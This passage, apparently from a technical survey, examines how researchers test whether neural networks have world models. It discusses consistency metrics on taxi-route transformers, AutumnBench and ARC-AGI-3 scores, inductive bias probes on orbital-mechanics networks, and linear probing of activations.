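The rook experiment suggests testing for such a heuristic by keeping the feature and reversing the correct response to it. Suppose the bag is transparent, but the woman is wearing a blindfold and a friend reads her the label. She should now believe that the bag contains chocolate. A model that reacts only to the word "transparent" will answer "popcorn". If it answers "chocolate", the tester can add that the woman then takes off the blindfold, which makes "popcorn" the right answer again. A heuristic can in principle cover these cases too, but with each reversal it must account for another factor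 that affects what the woman knows.

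## Checking that different answers fit one model of the environment

A set of heuristics can answer every question plausibly even though the answers can't all be true of the same world. Suppose a system predicts that the heavier side of a balance beam will go down if the sides differ by two or more weights, and otherwise that the side whose weights are farther from the center will. It predicts that one weight on peg 3 will go down against two on peg 2, two on peg 2 against three on peg 1, and three on peg 1 against one on peg 3. A system that gave each side a single value and compared the values couldn't make all three predictions.

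A tester can spot this contradiction without knowing any of the right answers. But a system can give consistent answers and still be wrong. The addition rule predicts balance in all three cases, and these predictions are consistent with one another, but the torques are 3, 4 and 3, so two of them are wrong. A thorough check therefore compares a system's answers both with one another and with the real environment.

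### Defining a place by the routes that lead out of it

Vafa and colleagues devised such a check in 2024 for worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite number of states and fixed rules for which inputs each state allows and where each input leads. In a street map, for example, the junctions are states and the turns are inputs. Suppose two-way streets connect four junctions in the shape of a U. A is at the top left, B is below A, C is to the right of B, and D is above C. No street runs between A and D.

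| Junction | Legal next turns | Legal pairs of turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | South | South–north, south–east |
| B | North, east | North–south, east–north, east–west |
| C | North, west | North–south, west–north, west–east |
| D | South | South–north, south–west |

Distinguishing A from D requires looking two turns ahead. Both allow only south as the first turn, but after going south, a taxi from A can go east and a taxi from D can't.

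The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalises this. In the smallest machine that describes a world, for any two states, at least one sequence of inputs is allowed from one but not the other. If two states allowed exactly the same sequences, merging them would give a smaller machine. Two routes to the same state must allow the same continuations, because what can happen next depends only on where a route ends.

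Each half of this argument gives a measure. *Compression* measures whether the system allows the same continuations after two routes that end in the same state. *Distinction* measures whether the system's continuations differ where they should after two routes that end in different states.

A system can fail both tests while making only legal predictions. Suppose every ride on the U starts at B, and a system remembers only the last turn. After a turn north, it predicts south, which is always legal. After a turn south, the taxi may be at B or C, but north is legal at both and is the most common next turn, so the system predicts north. A turn east always ends at C and a turn west always ends at B, so the system can predict a legal turn in those cases too. Yet it can't distinguish A from D, because the taxi reaches both by going north. It also fails on compression. "North, south" and "east,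 west" both bring the taxi back to B, but the system gives west some probability after the first route and none after the second.

Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

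The distinction score uses continuations that one state allows and the other doesn't, each ending at the first turn the other state doesn't allow. Recall is the share of these real distinguishing continuations that the system also allows from one state but not the other. Precision is the share of the system's own distinguishing continuations that are real. Two routes to the same state have no real distinguishing continuations, so the pair scores 1 for compression if the system has none either and 0 if it has any.

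### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The team applied these measures to transformers trained on taxi directions. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of travel separately. Each training example gives a ride's origin and destination, followed by a list of compass directions and an end marker. The training data doesn't include the map itself. The team trained one network on 2.9 million shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points. They trained a second on 31 million paths that were shortest after they randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

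For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The first network found the true shortest path 97% of the time. On older tests, nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe could usually recover the current intersection from the activations.

| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
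|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The true map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Compression is a severe test. For each pair of routes, the team sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked that the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The pair failed if even one turn did not meet that threshold. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of containing such a turn, the network would fail half the time. The random-walk network scored 100% when the team checked only one turn ahead, so its 0.50 reflects errors further along. A network trained on random games of Othello scored 0.98, which shows that a high score is possible.

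Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They generated 6,400 rides between random intersections, and their program added a false street only when a ride was impossible without one. The random-walk network's map included streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the team put random errors into correct rides at the same rate as the network's errors. This produced a map much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random errors.

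The practical consequence appeared when the team sometimes replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, forcing a detour. The table gives the percentage of rides that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest paths in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include at least one. About a third of rides failed, which suggests that this network rarely recovered from even a single detour. The random-walk network handled detours far better, although only 51% of its rides remained valid when the team replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

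### Whether the network had no map or lost its place

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the street map. But a network with a perfect map could also choose impossible turns if it tracked its location incorrectly. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a network has a bad map or has a good map but the wrong location.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. Probes also predicted which intersection a legal turn would lead to in 89.2% of cases, at intersections not used for training. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to the destination. The network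 then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

So this network had a good map, and Beckmann and colleagues attribute its errors to losing track of the taxi's position. The activation patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over and lead to a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happened most when a ride was already long but the destination was still far away. Such situations are very rare in training, because the random walks usually started about nine turns from their destination, whereas the rides used to draw the map had a median distance of 32.

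Beckmann and colleagues also examined the network's internal representations for 146 pairs of routes in the compression test. The network represented the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, including 94 pairs that failed the test. The represented location usually became wrong later, during the continuation. When the researchers moved the destination farther away and left the two routes unchanged, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a network fails to represent two routes as ending at the same place.

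The researchers then strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence that some of the failures occurred because the model lost track of its position, but compression remained well below 1, so the correction didn't remove them all.

For the shortest-path network, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with 90% accuracy, and their probes predicted the next intersection in only 23.5% of cases. The original probe's 91% was an average over examples, so busy intersections may have dominated it. "A very incomplete map" seems a fair description here, and it would explain why a single detour usually made the network fail. The networks with compression scores of 0.10 and 0.50 therefore seem to have had different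 faults, even though the scores look like two degrees of the same one.

### Applying the measures to language models

A tester who can only ask questions can still use the same idea. Vafa and colleagues gave language models statements about where three people were sitting in three seats. If two sets of statements leave the same seating plans open, any further statement should be possible after both or after neither. GPT-4 answered every question correctly when the statements fixed the whole plan, but scored only 0.21 on compression, which tests for this consistency.

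That score is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the team tried five further statements for each plan and counted a single disagreement as failure. A model that misjudged one statement in six at random would score about 0.20, even if it used the same method every time. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

A more basic limit is that the measures work only if the world has a finite number of states and the tester knows all of its rules. The same group later developed a test for other kinds of world, based on what a system learns from a few examples.

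### Different questions about an unfamiliar world

AutumnBench tests a system with several kinds of question about environments that it has to explore for itself. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 small environments, each a grid of coloured squares. Some resemble video games, and others imitate processes such as plant growth. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. While exploring, a player can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait, or reset the environment to its starting state. Exploration earns no points and lasts as long as the player likes.

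The player then takes one of three tests. In the hidden-frame test, the player watches a sequence in which part of the grid is covered and picks the missing part from six options. In the change test, one rule changes during play, and the player has to identify when. In the planning test, the player has to make part of the grid match a target pattern without using the reset. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129 problems.

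The table gives scores as percentages. Warrier and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, after the other five.

| Player | Overall | Hidden frame | Change | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6 | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
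| Qwen3-235B | 15.7 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |
| Random choices | – | 16.7 | – | 39.9 |
| People | 90.2 | – | – | – |

Twenty of the 517 participants tried each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their scores. The team used this instead of an average because many participants seemed to make little effort. On a problem scored as right or wrong, five successes out of 20 are enough for full marks. Each model had only one attempt. The typical participant probably scored well below 90%, but the gap between people and models is so large that a fairer comparison might not close it.

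Random play reached the planning target within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time, more often than any of the first five models. The models probably took far fewer steps, but reaching a target is still weak evidence of an internal model in the easier worlds, since random play always succeeded in nine of them.

A perfect model doesn't guarantee a high score either. As with the taxi network, a low score may reflect poor use of a good model. Warrier and colleagues wrote a program that could run each world's actual code, but it still did clearly worse than people on all three tests. One limitation was that its planner searched only ten steps ahead.

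The models' exploration gives better evidence that they often failed to learn the rules. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet concluded from its key presses that the arrow keys moved a blue square in odd directions. The test then showed the square moving when nobody had pressed anything, which the model could have discovered by waiting. People waited and reset much more often than the models. After a reset, they also tended to repeat nearly the same actions, as if to see the effect of one change. Warrier and colleagues suggest that this is why people learned more, but acknowledge that their data show only an association.

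The team compared how AutumnBench and other benchmarks rank the models, to see whether AutumnBench measures something of wider importance. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Other benchmark | What it tests | Models compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 6 | 0.89 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 5 | 0.70 |
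| TerminalBench | Working at a command line | 3 | 0.50 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 6 | 0.26 |

Warrier and colleagues interpret the correlation with SWE-bench Verified as a sign that the ability to model an environment also helps with software. But six models are too few to support much of a conclusion, and models that are stronger overall tend to rank higher on most tests. OpenAI also found that models could reproduce some of the original fixes in SWE-bench Verified from memory. The planning test alone correlated perfectly with TerminalBench, but that comparison covered only three models, which would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

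AutumnBench doesn't quite test whether one system's answers fit together. Players know which test is coming before they explore, and they explore afresh for each problem, so a model could do well on all three kinds of test by learning only what each one required. No participant took more than one kind. A stricter version would let a system explore once, give it all three tests without warning, and check whether its plans and predictions imply the same rules.

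### What a score on unfamiliar games adds

In 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, released a set of interactive games that people find easy. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to explore each game, form a model of it, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with how many people take.

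New games make memorised answers much less useful, and counting actions penalises exhaustive search. Exhaustive search was possible in an earlier preview of six games, which *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes. The preview ranked programs by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. A program could use those steps to record which action led from each screen to the next, and then look up a route. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents scoring by actions as a way to compare how efficiently people and machines learn.

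Winning efficiently is better evidence of an internal model than a high score on fixed questions, because the player has to learn how the game works from a few actions. But each level has one goal, so a player can ignore whatever doesn't affect it. A player who wins without touching a red block may not know what the block does. The score won't show this, but AutumnBench's change test might.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that shows a language model the screen and carries out its actions. If the harness also keeps an organised record of earlier moves and their results, that record may serve some of the functions of an internal model. The language model and harness together could then have a model of the game even if the language model alone does not.

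A tester could run the same network with and without the record to see how much the score depends on it. But a lower score without the record wouldn't prove that the network had failed to learn the rules, because it might have learned them and then not retained them.

### Robots that predict and robots that act

Some robots have an explicit predictive model, which forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible action so that a controller can choose an action. Others use a direct policy, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. A fair comparison would give both kinds the same tasks and see which succeeds more often.

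Few benchmarks do this. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, surveyed 160 benchmarks published since 2017 and found that only 11 (7%) explicitly compared the two kinds of system. Another 11 did so partially, and 138 not at all. Most benchmarks (113) measure whether a robot completes its task, while 43 score the quality of predictions without turning them into actions. Only four turn predictions into actions and score the result.

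Jena and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can yet say whether predictive models make robots better, or at which tasks. More comparisons would answer that, but they wouldn't show whether a robot with a direct policy had learned its own internal model during training, or whether a robot with a predictive model relies on it. To check the latter, a tester could compare the robot's predictions with its actions. If a robot told to keep a cup upright predicts that a push will knock it over and pushes it anyway, its predictions and actions don't come from the same model.

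## Seeing what the system learns from a few examples

A few examples never settle the rule behind them, so what a learner concludes depends partly on the learner. Suppose the lamp on the balance beam responds to one arm only, and lights for one weight on peg 4 but not for five weights on peg 1. These examples fit both a rule based on torque and a rule based on the number of weights. A learner who represents torque will expect the lamp to light for four weights on peg 1, because they produce the same torque as one weight on peg 4. A learner who only counts weights will expect it to stay dark, because four is closer to five than to one.

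A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than in others that fit them equally well. Every learner needs one. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, roughly, no learning method would beat any other on average if every possible rule were equally likely. A method that learns some rules easily must therefore be worse at others. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues proposed a behavioural test that measures inductive bias. They call it an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations.

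### Two scores

The tester first names the states and then invents many small datasets. In each one, a coin toss gives every state a label, and all inputs in that state share it. The tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and records each copy's predictions for the same new inputs. Let φ(x) be the state of input x, and let m(x) be the prediction for x after fine-tuning on a randomly chosen dataset. The two scores are

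respecting state = Pr[m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′)]

distinguishing state = Pr[m(x) ≠ m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)].

The first score is the chance that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and the second is the chance that two inputs in different states get different predictions. Neither score measures whether a prediction is correct, because the examples may not determine the labels of some states.

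The lamp example has four inputs and two states. One weight on peg 4 and four weights on peg 1 each have a torque of 4, while one weight on peg 5 and five weights on peg 1 each have a torque of 5. For each of the four possible lamps, both learners see the results for two arrangements, one weight on peg 4 and five weights on peg 1, and then predict the results for the other two.

| Lamp lights for | Seen: 1 on peg 4 | Seen: 5 on peg 1 | Torque learner: 4 on peg 1 | Torque learner: 1 on peg 5 | Weight counter: 4 on peg 1 | Weight counter: 1 on peg 5 |
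|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither torque | Dark | Dark | Dark | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| Torque 4 only | Lit | Dark | Lit | Dark | Dark | Lit |
| Torque 5 only | Dark | Lit | Dark | Lit | Lit | Dark |
| Both torques | Lit | Lit | Lit | Lit | Lit | Lit |

Suppose both learners also repeat what they have seen. The torque learner always treats the two arrangements with equal torque alike, so it scores 1 for respecting state. The weight counter treats them alike for only two of the four lamps, so it scores 0.5.

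The torque learner scores 0.5 for distinguishing state. A learner who follows the state can't expect more, because two coin tosses agree half the time. The weight counter scores 0.25 because it never distinguishes one weight on peg 4 from one on peg 5, or four weights on peg 1 from five, and it distinguishes the other two pairs half the time. A learner who always predicted "dark" would score 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it, so the tester needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative learner.

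### States that vary continuously

Two planets are almost never in exactly the same state, so for cases like this the test needs a measure of how similar two predictions are. The general version asks how well the prediction for one input can be worked out from the prediction for another, across all the datasets:

Î(x, x′) = −min E[ℓ(h(m(x)), m(x′))].

Here h is a function that guesses the second prediction from the first, ℓ is the error of that guess, and E is the average over datasets. The minimum uses the best h from the set the tester allows. In the planetary experiment, h leaves the prediction unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so Î is the negative of the average squared difference between the two predictions.

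The tester then calculates the same quantity for an ideal system. This system receives the true state and, for each dataset, finds the function of that state that fits best within a class the tester has chosen, such as linear functions. If the network generalizes from examples as the ideal system does, each pair of inputs will be equally similar for both systems. The points on a graph of the network's similarities against the ideal system's will then lie on the diagonal.

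### A walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues tried the simpler version on a walk along a line with two to five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step randomly picks a legal move, which can be left, right or staying put. They trained five kinds of network on 10 million tokens of these walks to predict the next move.

With five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal. As with the random moves in Connect 4, this is very little evidence about whether the networks tracked the walker, because staying put is legal everywhere.

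The team then fine-tuned each network on 100 datasets of 100 examples. For comparison, they did the same with copies that started from random parameters. The table gives the rescaled scores for five positions.

| Network | Respecting, untrained | Respecting, trained | Distinguishing, untrained | Distinguishing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
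| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Training on walks raised the respecting score of every network, so all of them had learned something about position. None came close to 1 on both scores, though the scores were high when the line had fewer positions. The transformer did worst. The other four networks keep a running summary and update it at each move, which suits a task that amounts to counting. All five networks did worse on Othello than on the line.

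The team suspected that the networks were sorting walks by which moves could come next. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, while each end of the line allows only two. Every network was worse at telling apart positions with the same legal moves. Mamba, for example, scored 0.76 on those pairs and 0.93 on the others. But positions with the same legal moves are also closer together. Counting each pair once, they are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs, so a network that sometimes miscounted by one would show much the same pattern.

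### Predicting orbits without the force

In the planetary experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that accurately predicts planets' positions has also learned the law of force that governs their motion. The question comes from the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to problems Kepler's geometry could not solve.

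They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets that did not affect one another, and recorded every body's position either weekly or every six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. Simply predicting that each planet stays where it was would reach about 0.998 one step ahead, measured against the average position in each orbit, so the transformer's R² is less impressive than it sounds. But its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the simple prediction, and it could also continue an orbit accurately for 100 steps.

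The state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. The team fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of these numbers. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also tested the force directly. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r is

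F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. The team fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system, with the correct force attached to 1% of the positions. Its predictions for the remaining positions were poor. A simple comparison system did well from the same few labels by averaging the forces at the two labelled points whose true states were most similar.

The last experiment used 10,000 simulated systems and considered only the size of the force. The team ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions for five random samples and got a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five cases when it was run on the comparison system's predictions.

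The results are good evidence that the network's predicted forces don't follow Newton's law, but not for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one test set and one fine-tuned network, which has a single function from inputs to predictions. If no short formula fits that function well, a search may return a different bad formula for each sample.

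### Two ways to predict the same orbit

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this failure to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 times the Earth–Sun distance, into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, which is random when training starts, so nothing in the initial lists indicates that bin 3,500 is closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12.

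Training only partly fixed this. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read each token's coordinate from its list of numbers in the published network, and reached an R² of 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these lists, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't place two bodies accurately can't work out the distance between them, and the force depends on that distance. But the network predicted the bin of the next position very accurately, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have represented positions better in a form that a linear probe on the tokens would miss.

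According to a formula fitted to small experiments with waves in place of orbits, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much training data to keep the map equally good. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes the map part of the input.

Vafa and colleagues had tried using ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to errors that build up when a network feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. Small mistakes grew until the planet fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to such mistakes. When the amount of noise and the number of bins were both well chosen, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size.

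The network still did not become Newtonian until the team shortened its context, the stretch of past positions it can use. They compared contexts of 100 and 2 positions, using linear probes to look for two sets of variables. One set was the size of the force and its two components. The other was the lengths of the ellipse's axes and a vector along the long axis.

| Context | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Forecasts |
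|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

With contexts between 2 and 100, the results changed gradually from one row to the other. Liu and colleagues say the forecasts are better because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Choosing between these networks by their forecasts would therefore mean picking the one with the less precise forces.

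Either set of variables is enough to predict every later position of the planet. The strength of the star's pull was the same for every orbit in this experiment, so a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse together with the planet's place and direction on it determines the position and velocity. The claim that a network represents "what governs the orbit" could therefore be true of both networks, whereas a claim about the force distinguishes between them.

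The two networks' predictions might differ if something pushed the planet sideways. A network that uses only the latest two positions would need just two new ones to predict correctly again. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would make errors for much longer, unless it had learned to ignore positions from before the push. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism will cope better with unfamiliar situations, but their experiments don't test this.

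There is also a simpler reason why the force is so easy to read with a context of 2. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The acceleration is therefore close to a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct output, so a linear probe could read its components from any activations that contained all three positions. This doesn't explain the result for the size of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions. But because the pull is the same in every system, the size of the force depends only on the planet's position, and a wide layer may let a probe approximate many functions of two coordinates. A probe on an untrained network of the same size would show how much of the 0.999 is due to training.

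The reply relies entirely on probes, which can't show that a network uses the information they detect. Liu and colleagues give a plausible reason for the earlier failure, but they did not fine-tune their networks on a few forces, so it remains unknown whether the network with a context of 2 would pass the original test.

### Whether positions reveal the force at all

The force on a planet also can't be worked out from its positions alone. If M is the star's mass and m the planet's, the force is GMm/r². Dividing by m to get the acceleration cancels m, so a light planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass. If Jupiter took the Earth's place, it would follow almost exactly the same path in almost exactly a year, but the Sun would pull it about 318 times as hard. A network that had discovered all of Newton's mechanics from positions could work out the acceleration but couldn't tell these two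 forces apart.

One fair objection to the test with 100 small datasets is that its labels could depend on the masses, which the ideal comparison system received directly and the network did not. Part of the gap between the two may therefore be due to the network lacking this information rather than failing to learn the law.

The objection is much weaker against the other results. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. In the test of the size of the force, the training data included two labelled points from every test orbit. One would have been enough in principle, because a learner who knows the force at one distance can calculate it at any other from the ratio of the squared distances.

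The team also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, with positions measured from their common centre of mass. These positions reveal both masses, because the lighter body moves farther from the centre and the orbital period gives the total mass. The network still did badly on a version of the small-dataset test that gave it two labelled points from each orbit, and the symbolic regression returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r). A lack of information about the masses therefore can't be the whole explanation.

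### Adding physics to the training

If a network doesn't learn the force by itself, a developer can try to teach it. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size as the original on binned positions of one planet and its star. Some versions also had to output a physical quantity, such as the force or the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The forecasts did not use these extra outputs, so any benefit had to come from changes to the rest of the network.

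Other versions changed how the network handled positions. One recorded the planet's position relative to its star. A second was also trained to predict how its own activations would change as the planet moved. A third had a component that proposed the next movement from the bodies' relative positions and motions.

For forecasting, each network received 32 positions from an orbit and predicted the next 128. For force learning, the team fine-tuned each network with 25 labelled forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions. A cosine of 1 means the predicted direction is correct, and 0 means it is perpendicular to the true one. The forecast errors are averages over three training runs, in squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The cosines come from a single run.

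| Version | Forecast error | Force direction |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| With angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| With force | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative positions and change signal | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Relative positions and movement component | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The network with the best forecasts had the worst force directions in this table. That agrees with the comparison of short and long contexts, although each direction score comes from a single run, which is weak evidence for any particular ranking. Planet mass can't explain the low scores, because the force always points toward the star and, as Christou and colleagues note, its direction doesn't depend on the planet's mass.

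Training on angular momentum seems to have improved the forecasts, but by less than the difference in average error. One run of the positions-only network had a very large error, which raised its average. Training on angular momentum gave the lower error in each of five runs, but the median error fell only from 0.18 to 0.13. The uncertainty interval for the original three-run difference, based on the 16 test systems, just includes zero.

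It isn't clear that conservation contributed to the improvement. As a control, Christou and colleagues trained networks on a quantity of similar size that changes along the orbit, and these networks did better than the angular-momentum networks in two of five runs. Angular momentum didn't help with the force either. The average cosine over five runs was 0.29 both with and without it.

Training on the force itself gave a higher average error, but the runs varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. In the one run that tested this, training on the force did not make its direction easier to learn afterwards. Learning the force would help a network that calculated the next position from it, but this training did not require that calculation.

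The paper's pendulum experiments include forecasts that do depend on the physics. A network learned to follow a pendulum from images, and a separate component learned an equation for the pendulum's acceleration. Using that equation to produce the forecasts cut the average error in the angle from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. The image network's own forecasts were identical with or without the extra component. When the team made gravity 1.5 times as strong, the equation's advantage disappeared (0.91 against 0.87), because the component had learned how pendulums accelerate under only one strength of gravity.

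### Running the test and reading the result

To try this on another network, a tester has to choose the states, generate the datasets and fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each, so that nothing carries over between them. It also helps to fine-tune an untrained copy on the same data. On the line, the untrained transformer already scored 0.74 for distinguishing positions, so the trained one's 0.68 can't clearly be attributed to its training. An ideal system is an equally useful comparison for the top of the scale, as long as it gets no information that is missing from the network's inputs.

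Simple rules can also score misleadingly well. On one orbit, Christou and colleagues replaced a network's predicted forces with a single average vector, and the direction score rose from 0.37 to 0.39. In many games, two sequences lead to the same position only if they contain the same moves in a different order. A network that recognised reordered moves would seem to track the position, so Vafa and colleagues built their Othello test entirely from reorderings of the same moves.

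The most serious weakness is that fine-tuning changes the network under test. After a little fine-tuning, a network may give nearly the same answer to every input, which makes it look good at respecting state and bad at distinguishing it. After a lot, it may have learned the states from the new labels or lost what it had learned before. In the Othello test, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's respecting score from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its distinguishing score from 0.36 to 0.85. Neither pair of scores is the true one, so the tester should report results for several amounts of fine-tuning and compare networks only under the same conditions.

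A high score doesn't prove that the network used the state in its original task. A network could carry a count of the walker's moves that had no effect on its predictions, and fine-tuning could connect that count to the new labels. A learner who knew every position on the line could still score low, because they might reasonably expect neighbouring positions to have the same label, and coin tosses often give them opposite ones. A child who represents torque but assumes that a lamp must light above some particular value could score low for the same reason. The tester can check for this by adding datasets in which the label changes only once along the line.

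Researchers can put the examples in a language model's prompt without changing its parameters, so outsiders can run this test on commercial models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, then asked for the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models had trained on large amounts of text about physics, but the prompt labelled the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. The models may have learned the law of gravitation but not applied it here, or they may not have learned it. A second prompt that named the quantity would help to separate these explanations. Newer models would need their own tests.

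## Reading variables out of a network

A researcher with access to a network's activations can use a probe to look for a governing variable in them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information that activations contain. It is less clear what researchers can conclude from the presence of that information.

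### Drawing a map from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used the standard procedure to try to extract a map of the world from Llama-2.

1. Choose a variable and collect cases with known values. Their sets included 39,585 places with latitude and longitude, and 37,539 historical figures with the year each one died.
2. Run each case through the network and record the activations at a fixed point. They took the last token of each name, at every layer.
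3. Fit a probe to the activations for some of the cases.
4. Score its predictions on the remaining cases.
5. Repeat for the other layers, and with a more flexible probe.

For a layer with d units, a linear probe predicts the variable y from the activations a₁ to a_d as

ŷ = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d.

Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights w by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw².

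If each row of a matrix A holds the activations for one case, and Y holds the true values, the best weights are W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY. The penalty λ keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe on a layer of 8,192 units could usually fit 8,000 places exactly, even if someone had assigned their coordinates at random. This is also why only the score on new cases counts:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

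where ȳ is the average of the true values. If three new torques are 4, 6 and 8 and the probe predicts 5, 6 and 8, R² is 1 − 1/8, or about 0.88. If it predicts 8, 6 and 4, R² is 1 − 32/8, or −3, so a bad probe can do much worse than guessing the average. For a variable with categories, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and picks the largest, and the score is the share of correct picks.

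The table gives R² for the largest Llama-2 model, at a layer 60% of the way through the network.

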